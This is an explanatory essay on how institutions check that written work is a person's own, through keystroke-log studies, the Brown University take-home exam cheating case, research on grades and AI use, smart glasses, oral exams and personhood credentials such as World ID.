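Google Docs and Microsoft Word can keep a version history, which stores earlier versions of a document with the time and the editing account for each. Grammarly Authorship, which a writer switches on before drafting, also tracks how text entered the document. Its report separates typed text from pasted and AI-generated text and can replay the drafting. In Turnitin Clarity, a writing space that a school provides, teachers can see which passages a student pasted, how long the student spent, a replay of the draft, and any chats with the built-in AI assistant.

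These records make pasting easy to spot. If 1,500 words appear in a single second, a reviewer can reasonably ask why, though the writer may have drafted them elsewhere. But if someone retypes a chatbot's answer, the record shows ordinary typing, and distinguishing that from composing requires much more detailed data.

### What a keystroke log contains

The Duolingo English Test, which candidates take remotely, collects keystroke data. A member of the test's team said in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that 6,000 programmes worldwide trusted the results. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test logs which key the candidate pressed, when and for how long, as well as the length of the text so far and the cursor's position. The test also logs mouse movements.

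Suppose a log shows key presses at 0, 130, 270 and 2,900 milliseconds. The first two intervals are ordinary typing and the last is a pause. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) counts pauses above 0.2 seconds and above 2 seconds. The lower threshold excludes most delays that come only from moving the fingers, while pauses above 2 seconds usually reflect planning or revision. The typing between two pauses, or between two revisions, is called a burst. The log also shows how much the writer deleted and how often they went back to insert something.

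Composing should look different from copying because it involves more work. Hao and Fauss (2024), in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, describe four processes: coming up with an idea, putting it into words, typing the words and evaluating the result. A copyist already has the ideas and the wording, and has little to evaluate except typing errors. Crossley's averages fit this account:

| | Composed essays | Copied essays |
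|---|---|---|
| Average pause, counting those over 0.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |
| Pauses in the middle of a word | 409 | 765 |

The last row is the only one in which copyists have the higher count of interruptions. They probably stop mid-word to look back at the text they are copying.

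The order of the intervals matters too, because a difficult sentence can slow a writer down for several words, and averages don't show this. Niu and colleagues compared models given only summary statistics with models also given the sequence of keystrokes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the summary models detected 11–13% of copied responses, and the best sequence model detected 41%.

### How often the software is right

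Crossley and colleagues report the most impressive figure, 99% accuracy in telling composed essays from retyped ones. They took 500 good essays that online workers had composed in up to 30 minutes, before ChatGPT's release, and paid other workers to retype them word for word. Their best model made three errors on a held-out test set of 300 essays. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model mistook one or two composed essays for copies. The test set had only 150 composed essays, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 4% or 5%. The copyists also had no reason to disguise what they were doing.

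ETS, the company behind the TOEFL and GRE exams, has found similar results. Hao and Fauss report an accuracy of over 95% in a controlled experiment and over 90% in large-scale assessments. These figures are not false positive rates, but a model with 90% accuracy would flag one honest writer in ten if it misclassified honest and dishonest writers equally often.

Duolingo's study is more informative because it used real exam sessions from 2024, with 12,000 copied responses and 126,000 clean ones. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.95 but caught only 41% of copied responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that figure excludes the most careful cheats, because a response counted as copied only if proctors had confirmed it with video and an AI-text detector.

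Niu and colleagues conclude that the model treats honest test takers from different regions about equally, because it cleared between 97.2% and 99.8% of them in every large region. But it wrongly flagged about 2.8% of honest test takers from Eastern Asia and 0.2% of those from Northern America, a twelvefold difference. If 1% of test takers in each region copied and the model caught 41% of them, about 13% of its flags would be correct in Eastern Asia, compared with about 65% in Northern America.

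Duolingo doesn't act on an alert until a human proctor has reviewed the recording. To test this safeguard, Belzak, Niu and Lee (*When Machines Mislead*, 2025) secretly attached false copying alerts to 170 sessions that had already passed review. Proctors rejected only 50% of the false alerts. The company then changed its guidelines, which had allowed "irregular typing patterns" to count as support for an alert about irregular typing. The new guidelines told proctors to drop the alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour. In a second test with different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts.

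The proctors were also more likely to reject false alerts about Western test takers than about Chinese ones. In the first test they rejected 68% of those about Western test takers and 18% of those about Chinese ones. The gap was smaller in the second test, at 87% and 71%, though each group contained 30 people or fewer. Real false alerts may be harder to reject than these planted ones, which came from sessions the model had rated as unlikely to involve copying.

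### The KLiCKe study

Crossley's composed essays come from a larger collection, the KLiCKe corpus. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) used the records of 4,971 of its writers to train a simple classifier on seven features of their typing, testing it on each writer after training it on the others. The two most useful features were how varied the intervals between keystrokes were and how strongly each interval correlated with the next. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 across four kinds of cheating. If the scores of cheats and honest writers followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 16% of cheats while wrongly flagging 1% of honest writers.

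Condrey also proposes comparing the timing of the typing with the words. Someone composing should hesitate longer before an unexpected word or a complicated construction, because they are still working it out, while a copyist's speed should depend mostly on how well they type. The proposed measure is the rank correlation between each word's complexity and the interval before it, which Condrey puts at 0.35–0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The two averages are 1.82 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

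The idea is promising because a slow typist who hesitates before hard words still gets a positive correlation. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the corpus suggests. KLiCKe contains no copied essays, so Condrey simulated the cheating used to calculate the AUROC and took the copying correlations from other studies. In the largest of these studies, 168,000 people typed short set sentences. Some of the difference in correlations may therefore come from the task rather than from whether the typist was composing.

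### Why the studies disagree

*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) concludes that timing alone can show that a human typed a text but not that the human thought of the words. Its data are also a good reason to distrust results from tests that use set phrases. On a simple measure of how much the intervals between keystrokes vary, composing and copying differed by 1.28 standard deviations (d) when people copied fixed phrases, but by only 0.14 in 34 sessions of copying AI-generated essays. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of composers would catch about 15% of people copying fixed phrases and 1.4% of those copying AI-generated essays.

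A typist can remember a short phrase and type it at an even pace. Someone copying an essay has to keep pausing to read ahead and find their place again. This can't be the whole explanation, since Crossley's workers copied entire essays and the model still detected nearly all of the copies. But that model also used insertions and deletions, and the workers had instructions to reproduce the text exactly. A student who improves a chatbot's answer while typing it will make some of the revisions that the model associates with composing.

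Rewording makes detection harder still. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, had 90 students answer questions unaided and then answer with a chatbot's help, rewording its output. F1 scores, which combine the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are correct, reached 97–99% on structured typing tasks, such as retyping a speech by Steve Jobs, but only 76–87% on the reworded answers. Even those lower scores may be too high, because the unaided session always came first and practice could explain part of the difference in typing between the two sessions.

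Accuracy also falls when testing conditions differ from training conditions. In the project's earlier paper, *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), it was 75–86% when the conditions matched and 52–81% when they didn't. The low end is barely better than chance. A university that buys such software will usually face mismatched conditions, since its students, keyboards and assignments differ from the developer's.

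Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the method. ETS funded its own research, and its staff are the inventors on a patent for the technique (Deane, Choi and colleagues, 2023, *Behavior-based Electronic Essay Assessment Fraud Detection*). Duolingo sells the exam it studied, although it also published some of the least favorable results. Crossley's team plans to build its model into its own learning platform. One of Mehta's co-authors works at Adobe, and Condrey's firm, Writerslogic, publishes software for verifying authorship.

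### Proving facts about the process without revealing it

A full keystroke log gives a university much more than it needs, including every abandoned sentence. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, proposes a way to keep the log private. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method (also used in digital identity schemes) for proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The procedure works as follows:

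1. A program on the writer's computer records the typing and creates a checkpoint about every 30 seconds. Each checkpoint summarises the typing in 12 or more numbers, such as how varied the intervals were.
2. The program locks these numbers in a cryptographic commitment, which hides them but stops the writer from changing them later.
3. Meanwhile it runs a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another. Extra computers can't speed this up, so nobody can fabricate an hour's record in a few seconds.
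4. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the latest changes to the document, the locked numbers and the previous checkpoint. Altering one checkpoint would break the link to all the later ones.
5. When the session ends, the program produces a proof that the hidden numbers fell within the normal human range, that the long calculation was genuine, that the times were in order and that the fingerprints match.

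The university checks the proof and learns only whether it is valid. An Apple M3 computer takes 23.4 seconds to produce the proof for an hour of writing. The proof is 256 bytes long and takes about 8 milliseconds to check. The proof doesn't identify the writer, so the university would also need a signature from the student.

The cryptography protects the writer's privacy, but the proof can't be better evidence of authorship than the typing tests inside it. A person who copies an essay by typing it out will usually produce typing measurements in the human range. Condrey therefore adds a test of how much the writer revised, which partly gives up the privacy because the university has to see some editing statistics. In an evaluation where all the cheating was simulated, the test rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of copyists at the chosen threshold. Condrey calibrated it on ScholaWrite,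 a dataset that has 143 writers according to Condrey's paper and 10 according to the KLiCKe paper.

The very low error rates that Condrey calculates for whole sessions assume that a cheat has to pass all 120 checkpoints in an hour, but an honest writer would have to pass them all too. If each of 12 numbers independently has a 99.73% chance of falling in the normal range, an honest writer passes one checkpoint about 97% of the time and all 120 only about 2% of the time. In real typing these results aren't independent, so a typical typist would do far better and an unusual one might fail constantly. A workable system would have to tolerate some failures, which would also help cheats.

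Condrey does not solve the problem of documents that mix the writer's own passages with pasted AI text. The writer's passages pass every test, and a pasted passage can look like an unusually large revision. The gap is serious because, in the UK student poll, mixing was more common than inserting AI text unedited.

### Who pays for the proof

Keystroke logs can reveal private information about a writer as well as how an essay was written. ETS tested whether typing patterns could show that the same person had written two essays, using 3,110 pairs by the same person and 3,110 by different people. Hao and Fauss report that the method misjudged 4.7% of the pairs in each group. That accuracy helps an exam company catch impostors, but it also means that an "anonymous" log may identify its author. Condrey cites research linking typing patterns to early Parkinson's disease and to emotional states.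 Rounding the timings to 5 milliseconds should make people harder to identify, although Condrey has only modelled this, not tested it.

The method also works least well for people who already have difficulty writing. Someone who types with two fingers may pause in the middle of easy words, and a person writing in a second language may pause to find a word even when copying. Motor impairments, screen readers and stress change the timing too. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing. A student who drafts on paper and then types up the result is copying, but from their own work. Condrey recommends comparing people with their own baseline and offering alternatives such as an oral exam.

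Condrey's two proposals conflict over what should happen to students who refuse to be recorded. The KLiCKe paper recommends voluntary recording, with no grade penalty for declining. The cryptographic paper assumes that institutions will require a proof and treat its absence as a failure. Under that rule, students would have to prove their innocence before anyone had accused them, and a student whose laptop crashed would be in the same position as one who cheated. The English student ombudsman, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the university.

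### What a draft history can do for the accused

A wrongly accused writer can offer a draft history as evidence without any of these tools. It might show an argument changing over two weeks, and a paragraph that the writer moved twice and then deleted. A cheat could produce something similar, but most people who paste in a chatbot's answer don't.

Suppose 90% of honest essays and 20% of AI-written ones have a gradual history like this. Producing one then divides the odds of AI use by 4.5. In the earlier example of a detector that often misjudges writers like the accused, a flagged essay had a 47% chance of being AI-written. If the history is independent of the flag, having one would lower that chance to about 16%, and lacking one would raise it to about 88%. The 90% and 20% figures don't apply to someone who dictates or drafts on paper.

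An examiner can also use a history to ask specific questions, such as why the writer dropped a source or reversed a conclusion. An ordinary version history is usually enough for this, and the writer can decide whether to show it. It has to exist before any accusation, so a student whose program saves only the final file should keep dated copies.

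## Supervised exams: the Brown University course tested twice

A teacher who has only the students' finished answers can test them again under supervision and compare the results. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, did this in spring 2026 with ECON 1170, an advanced undergraduate course in welfare economics and social choice theory.

Serrano had always held the course's exams in person. On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine in a Brown classroom during an economics review session. Brown then cancelled nearly all of that term's remaining in-person exams (Brown University, 2025). Two of the wounded students were enrolled in Serrano's spring course, and others were anxious about sitting in a classroom, so he let students take both the midterm and the final at home. Pascual (2026) reports in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*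 that the course, which had never had more than 30 students, enrolled 86 this time.

The midterm was closed-book, and students signed an integrity pledge. They had practically unlimited time, which let Serrano set harder questions than usual. He changed some assumptions of the models taught in class and asked students to prove whether certain statements still held.

| | Take-home midterm (March) | Supervised final (May) |
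|---|---|---|
| Students who took it | 86 | 59 |
| Time allowed | practically unlimited | three hours |
| Average score | 96 | 48.6 |
| Averages in earlier years | 65–80 | never below 65 |
| Extremes | 40 scored 100 | 19 failed, including three who scored 0 |

Both the midterm scores and the answers made Serrano suspicious. One question had a short, direct proof, but many students had used a convoluted argument by contradiction. When the graders gave ChatGPT the question, it produced the same kind of argument. Serrano told the class that the final would now take place in person. He would count the midterm if the two exams had roughly similar score distributions, and void it otherwise.

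Press accounts differ on what happened to the 27 students who didn't take the final. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, writes that all 27 dropped the course. The Inside Higher Ed report excerpted in beSpacific's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat* is more precise, saying that 18 dropped it and nine stayed enrolled but didn't take the exam. Pascual says in one place that 89 students took the midterm, but this is probably a mistake, because 59 and 27 make 86.

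### Evidence about the class

Of the 27 students who left or stayed away, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. If leaving were unrelated to the midterm score, about 13 of them should have had a perfect score, and 22 is more than four standard deviations higher. Students with top marks normally have the least reason to drop a course.

Their departure doesn't explain the fall in the average. Even if all 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, the other 59 must have averaged at least 93 for the whole class to average 96. Those 59 therefore lost an average of about 45 points between the two exams. The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026) describes papers handed in blank, which may account for some of the three zeros on the final. Leaving out all three would raise the final's average only to about 51.

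Scores could have fallen for innocent reasons. The two exams had different questions, and only the classroom exam had a time limit, which was three hours. Some students had enrolled expecting two take-home exams and may have prepared less. Returning to a classroom may also have been very hard for students still frightened after the shooting.

The class may also have been weaker than usual, because ECON 1170 normally attracted a few very good students and the promise of take-home exams probably brought in weaker ones. That would help explain the worst final exam results in the course's history. But it would also make the midterm more suspicious, because a weaker class would have scored at least 16 points above the usual range on a harder exam. Stress and time pressure in May also can't explain why so many students chose ChatGPT's odd proof in March.

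All this is strong evidence of widespread cheating, but some of the cheating may not have involved AI. Serrano told the student newspaper that students who often studied together had handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions (The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*). They may have copied from one another. Others may have looked at their notes, which the closed-book rule also forbade. The scores alone can't distinguish these kinds of cheating from AI use, and the shared proof is evidence of AI use only for the students who submitted that proof.

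### Evidence about one student

Serrano estimated that at least 50 students cheated. If about 50 did, including all 27 who missed the final, then about 23 of the 59 who took it had cheated and 36 had not. But only two of the 59 scored within 10% of their midterm result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. On those figures, most of the honest students' scores must also have fallen substantially.

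A stricter test might look only for very large falls. Suppose that 30 of the 59 had cheated, and that marks fell by at least 30 points for 90% of the cheats and 30% of the honest students. The test would flag 27 cheats and about nine honest students, so about a quarter of the accusations would be false. These percentages are invented. Serrano couldn't measure the real ones because he didn't know which students were honest. The contradiction proof is better evidence against an individual than a fall in marks, though an honest student can also come up with a clumsy proof.

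Brown's misconduct procedure requires evidence about individuals. Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026) quotes Inside Higher Ed's account of the dispute. Serrano sent his data to the academic code committee in May. After he went public in late June, the committee asked him to file a separate complaint against each suspected student, with a copy of the exam. He had called the university's response "meek", and Brown replied that he had not supplied the details it needed to decide the allegations. The committee might have struggled even with those details, as a former member told The Brown Daily Herald in *Guilty or not guilty* (2025) that it had no standardised method for cases involving AI.

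Serrano voided the midterm and raised the weight of the final from 50% to 80%, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. Mugglehead's *‘Largest AI cheating scandal in Ivy League history’* (2026) adds that he lowered the pass mark to 40%, which isn't in the other accounts. Grades now depended mostly on work that he could be fairly sure the students had done themselves. He applied the same rule to everyone, so he didn't need a misconduct finding against any student.

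This solution suits a credential, which is supposed to show what a student can do, but it can harm honest students. Someone who honestly earned a high midterm score and then panicked in the exam room lost the better result, and had enrolled on different terms. The student with the top score on the final lost nothing, having scored 95 on both exams (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*). Cheats who dropped the course escaped both the exam and a misconduct record.

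### Half a million grades in Texas

One class in an unusual term can't show how common this pattern is. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, looked for it in 507,076 enrolments at a large Texas research university. The data cover 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025.

Chirikov first measured how much of each course's work AI could do. A language model listed the tasks in every syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and the share of writing and coding tasks became the course's exposure score. The analysis then compared how grades changed in courses with different scores:

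Y_ct = α_c + λ_t + β(Post_t × Exposure_c) + ε_ct

Y_ct is the share of A grades in course c and year t. α_c accounts for some courses always grading more generously than others, and λ_t accounts for changes that affect every course in the same year. Post_t is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before, and ε_ct is the unexplained remainder. β is the additional rise in the share of A grades after ChatGPT in a course with an exposure of 1, compared with a course with an exposure of 0.

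The estimate for β is 13 percentage points, the figure most news reports give, but it compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with one that has neither. The average course had an exposure of 0.24, which implies a rise of about 3 points. Across all courses, the average share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

Chirikov tested whether grades rose because students were learning more with AI's help by splitting the courses by how much homework and other unsupervised work counted towards the grade. Where it counted for little, exposure to AI had almost no effect on the share of A grades (1.7 points, with a standard error of 4.6). Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. If students had learned more, they should have done better on supervised exams too. Chirikov also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student,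 and found no effect.

The 16-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 29 points. The data also don't record who used AI or whether the course allowed it. By 2025, 63% of the courses had an AI policy, and some of the better grades may reflect permitted help. So the study is good evidence that unsupervised grades have become a less reliable guide to ability, but it can't measure hidden assistance.

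The paper also doesn't show that weak students are now getting top marks, although Chirikov told Axios that "a C student" is now an A student (*The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, 2026). The rise in A grades comes mostly from fewer A-minus and B-plus grades. The share of Cs fell by only about one point, which is not statistically significant.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

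Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed the same pupils in both kinds of work, as Serrano did. Their data cover 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China, with up to three years of results for each. Around 80% had started using AI by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in these pupils' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

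After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach 24% for high school and 18% for college.

About 81% of the AI users fitted a pattern of outsourcing, finishing their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users and then scoring poorly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got higher homework scores than them and similar exam scores, so they were apparently using AI for help without skipping the work.

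The effect may be smaller than it first appears. A 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations of the pupils' average scores, enough to move a mid-ranked pupil below about 92% of the others. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects makes the standard deviation unusually small, and that the effect is about half as large when measured the usual way, for a single subject. Pupils also chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. If some started because they were losing interest in school, their scores might have fallen anyway.

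The study suggests another reason why ECON 1170's final went so badly. A student who has AI do the exercises gets a homework mark that overstates their ability, and also misses the practice that would have prepared them for the exam. The gap between unsupervised and supervised scores therefore reflects both inflated marks and lost learning. A teacher who attributes the whole gap to cheating on one midterm will overestimate that cheating. Two of Serrano's colleagues told The Brown Daily Herald about similar changes. One had seen "perfect performance" on homework and poor performance on tests, and the other had seen exam scores fall although the content had stayed roughly the same for a decade.

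### The return to supervision

Serrano has given up take-home exams and will no longer count weekly homework towards grades. At Princeton, under an honor code dating from 1893, professors handed out the exam and left the room, and students promised not to cheat and to report anyone who did. In May 2026 the faculty voted to put a proctor in every exam room from 1 July. Stanford has begun allowing proctors too, according to Svrluga.

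The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* cites a survey in which 29.9% of Princeton students admitted cheating on at least one exam or assignment, mostly with AI. The figure includes work done at home, so it doesn't measure cheating in the unsupervised exam rooms alone. But it suggests that a signed promise is weak evidence of honest work, as Serrano also found.

Some honest students want supervision. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, a student in an advanced engineering class recalls being shocked by the high average on a take-home test, and says many friends now avoid courses with take-home tests. If honest students avoid these courses while others enroll because of the tests, as probably happened at Brown, the share of cheaters in those courses will rise even if nobody becomes more willing to cheat.

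Organisations that moved their tests online during the pandemic have also brought most candidates back to test centres. ACCA, a global accountancy body, announced in December 2025 that it would end remote exams from March 2026, except in special circumstances. The Law School Admission Council did the same from August 2026 for the LSAT, which US law schools use in admissions, but kept a remote option for candidates with certain medical needs or serious difficulty travelling.

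Remote proctoring is weaker than an exam room because the candidate controls the surroundings. The proctor sees only the webcam feed and the shared screen. A wandering gaze may be the only sign of a second screen behind the camera or another person out of view, and honest candidates also look away from the screen. At a test centre, the organiser chooses the computer and the desk, and can check what the candidate brings in. But the candidate has to travel there, which is easy for someone in a large city and may be impossible for someone who is ill.

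### Smart glasses

A supervised exam is good evidence of unaided work only if candidates can't use an AI model during it. Collecting phones at the door doesn't always keep them from doing so. Why Evolution Is True reports a professor's account of students who brought two phones and used the second in the bathroom. Svrluga describes calculators with a built-in camera and generative AI, including one sold with the slogan "Snap. Solve. Done."

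Glasses are harder to control. A small camera in the frame can photograph the question and send it to a model, often through a phone in the wearer's pocket. The answer appears on the lens or plays through a speaker near the ear, so the candidate can keep looking at the paper and writing as an honest candidate would. After a case in New Zealand in 2026, an assessment expert told Times Higher Education that wearable AI had dealt a "death blow" to exams in their present form.

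One case can't show how common cheating with smart glasses is, because the share of cheats that invigilators catch is unknown. One case means one cheat if they notice every pair of glasses, but suggests about 50 if they notice one pair in 50. Someone could measure the detection rate, for example by sending in volunteers with smart glasses and counting how many the invigilators find.

"Death blow" seems too strong for now. Many smart glasses depend on a paired phone, so finding and removing candidates' phones would disable them. Staff can also inspect frames at the door. An exam board could copy FIDE, which punishes chess players for having a banned device in the hall without needing to prove that they used it. But inspection will get harder as the electronics shrink, and many candidates can't read the paper without their glasses. A board that bans smart glasses needs staff who can tell them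 from ordinary ones, and a spare pair for anyone whose only prescription lenses are in a smart frame.

If these checks fail, Serrano's method also fails. A student who used AI at home and smart glasses in the exam room would get two similar scores, which would be taken as a sign of honesty. The method would then mainly catch students who cheated at home but couldn't afford the glasses or didn't dare to wear them.

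### Oral exams

Smart glasses help less in an oral exam, because the candidate has to respond within seconds while an examiner watches. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania is one of a small but growing number of universities that train staff to give oral exams. One teacher there, Hammer, forbids AI in written assignments but admits to students that she can't enforce the ban. Her students also have to defend their papers face to face, which she expects to be very stressful for anyone who didn't write theirs. She says the aim is to stop students losing skills, not to prevent cheating.

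The main drawback is the time it takes examiners. A 20-minute exam for each of Serrano's 86 students would take almost 29 hours, or 57 hours of staff time with two examiners. For his usual class of up to 30, one examiner could finish within ten hours. When exams are spread over a long schedule, students who go first can also tell the others what to expect, so the examiner needs many equally difficult questions.

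A short exam is also less reliable, since the mark depends heavily on which questions come up. Reliability here means the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between students. If one question has a reliability of r, an exam of k similar questions has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, four questions give a reliability of about 0.63, and twelve give about 0.84. Four questions might be enough to notice that a student can't explain their own essay at all, but they are a weak basis for deciding between a B and an A. The formula also assumes that the examiner marks consistently. An examiner who is tired at the end of the day, or who likes a confident manner, adds errors that more questions won't remove.

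Oral exams are harder to mark fairly than written ones because the examiner knows who the student is. A strong accent or a stammer may affect the mark, and some students freeze when someone watches them. Fixed questions, a written marking scheme and a recording for a second examiner would help. But fixed questions limit the examiner's freedom to follow up on answers, which is the main advantage of an oral exam for verification.

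AI can reduce the cost of oral exams. Norton (2026), in *NYU professor creates AI exams to ‘fight fire with fire’*, describes how Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, had an AI run an oral exam after noticing suspicious work. He put the cost of examining 36 students at about $15. Most of the students said the exam was more stressful than a written one, though most also agreed that it tested their understanding. A trial with 36 students is too small to show whether an AI examiner treats people with different accents equally. Someone also has to supervise the room, because a candidate alone with the AI examiner can read out answers from another model.

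Interviewing a random sample takes less time. If a teacher picks 10% of the class after each of eight assignments, each student has a 57% chance of at least one interview during the course (1 − 0.9^8). For 86 students, that means about nine interviews per assignment, or a little over two hours at 15 minutes each. Students don't know which assignment they might have to explain, so they have a reason to understand all of them. Random selection also avoids the accusation implied by an interview that follows a detector's flag.

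A poor interview still doesn't prove that the student used AI, since people forget what they wrote and some explain badly. The teacher can avoid that question in the same way as Serrano, by announcing beforehand that the interview counts towards the grade and marking what the student can explain.

### What a three-hour exam can't measure

Serrano liked take-home exams because unlimited time let him find out how far students could go with an unfamiliar problem. A three-hour exam has to use problems that a good student can solve in an hour or less. It favors people who work fast, and its scores can't show whether a student would have found the proof with more time.

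Other abilities take weeks to demonstrate, so an exam can't test them. A dissertation tests whether a student can choose a question, find the sources that matter and abandon an argument that isn't working. A software project tests whether a student's code still works after the requirements change. An exam without AI also doesn't show how well a student works with AI, such as whether they notice errors in a model's proof. Many employers will care more about that than about unaided work.

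Universities can keep such assignments in the open lane of a scheme like Bath's. A course could combine a long project like this with a conversation about the student's choices and a supervised exam on the basics that the student must pass. The supervised part would have to cover whatever the student must be able to do alone, which might be a large part of the course for a nurse who has to calculate doses but very little for a film student.

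The remaining problem is that students may practice less. Serrano's homework will no longer count toward the grade, which removes the reward for having AI do it but also one reason to do it at all. In the Chinese data, exam scores held up for the pupils who kept working through their homework. If a course relies entirely on a final exam, the exam will accurately measure what students learned from practice, but some may not realize they needed the practice until they take it.

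## World ID and other proofs of personhood

A website's operator sees only accounts, and one person may control thousands of them, whereas an exam invigilator can see how many people are in the room. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one attacker poses as many people, for example to cast more votes, claim more free trials or come back after a ban. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on repealing net neutrality protections in 2017, bots generated nearly 18 million of the replies, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

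A small number of fake people can change a close result. If a poll of 1,500 people splits 51% to 49%, the leader is ahead by 30 answers, so adding 31 fake answers for the other side reverses the result.

Websites have long relied on CAPTCHAs, which test behaviour with puzzles that people find easy and programs used to find hard. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites software that passes every challenge of one common CAPTCHA in no more attempts than a person needs. Personhood schemes instead establish that someone is a person, usually through an offline step, and then give that person a reusable digital proof.

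### The 2024 proposal

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, set two requirements for a personhood credential.

One requirement is that each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so the issuer has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already holds one. It also has to make credentials expire or regularly re-check their holders, because people may lose, sell or lend them.

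The other is that nobody can trace a holder from one site to the next, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A service learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if it asks, that the visitor hasn't already used it there.

A single worldwide issuer could most strictly enforce a limit of one credential per person, but it could also shut someone out of much of the internet. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts, which is tolerable for most purposes because that person could otherwise open thousands.

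In 2024, AI could not pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography, and the design relies on both of these limits. If an AI found a weakness in an issuer's cryptography, the issuer would have to replace it.

### From an iris to an anonymous proof

World ID is the largest scheme of this kind. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, built it around a spherical camera called the Orb. The project began as Worldcoin and gave a new cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who let the Orb scan their eyes.

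WorldDAO's *worldcoin protocol* describes the original design. Enrolment starts when the person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The person then visits an Orb, which photographs their face and eyes, checks that they are physically present and turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) gives the length of this iris code as 12,800 bits.

Two photographs of the same iris rarely produce identical codes, so the system looks for similar ones. It counts how many bits differ between the new code and each earlier one, leaving out unusable bits, such as those obscured by an eyelid. If few enough differ, it treats the person as already enrolled. It repeats the comparison for 31 slightly rotated versions of the code, in case the person's head was tilted. With 18 million people enrolled, this requires about 560 million comparisons for each eye.

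A phone that recognises its owner's face has to compare it with only one stored face. A newcomer at an Orb has to differ from everyone who came before. If N people have enrolled and the chance of a false match with any one of them is q, the chance of wrongly turning the newcomer away is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q were one in a billion, this probability would be about 1.8% with 18 million people enrolled and 63% with a billion. A worldwide scheme therefore needs a far lower q than a phone does. Eye disorders may also make iris recognition less accurate, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

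An iris code is sensitive because nobody can change their irises after a leak. World therefore has several organisations compare the codes through multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result together without seeing the data. In a simple version, the system might split the number 7 into 52, −81 and 36, which add up to 7, and give one part to each organisation. None of them can recover the 7 alone. To add two split numbers, each organisation adds the parts it holds. More complex steps let them count the bits that differ between two codes.

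Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) states that the Orb sends an encrypted copy of the data to the person's phone and then deletes its own, so that only the person has a copy. But the organisations running the check must keep their parts of the code to compare newcomers with, so the scheme's privacy depends on them not combining those parts. World told Forrester that the three organisations were independent of it, and that contracts and technical barriers prevent them from accessing the underlying data.

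If the check finds no match, the person's public key goes into a registry. When the person uses the credential, their phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret key for one of the registry's entries, without revealing which one.

A common illustration of such a proof uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who can't tell them apart. A woman claims that the balls are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see the colours, she is always right. If she is bluffing, she has a one-in-two chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 rounds he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

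World ID's proof replaces these rounds with a single mathematical message. The system reduces the registry to one short fingerprint by combining the entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains. The phone therefore doesn't need to send the whole registry. For 18 million entries, it can prove membership by following about 25 of these steps, all hidden inside the proof.

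The message also has to stop people from signing up twice. It therefore includes a code called a nullifier, which depends on three things, according to World ID's *world_id_primitives*:

nullifier = F(user, service, action)

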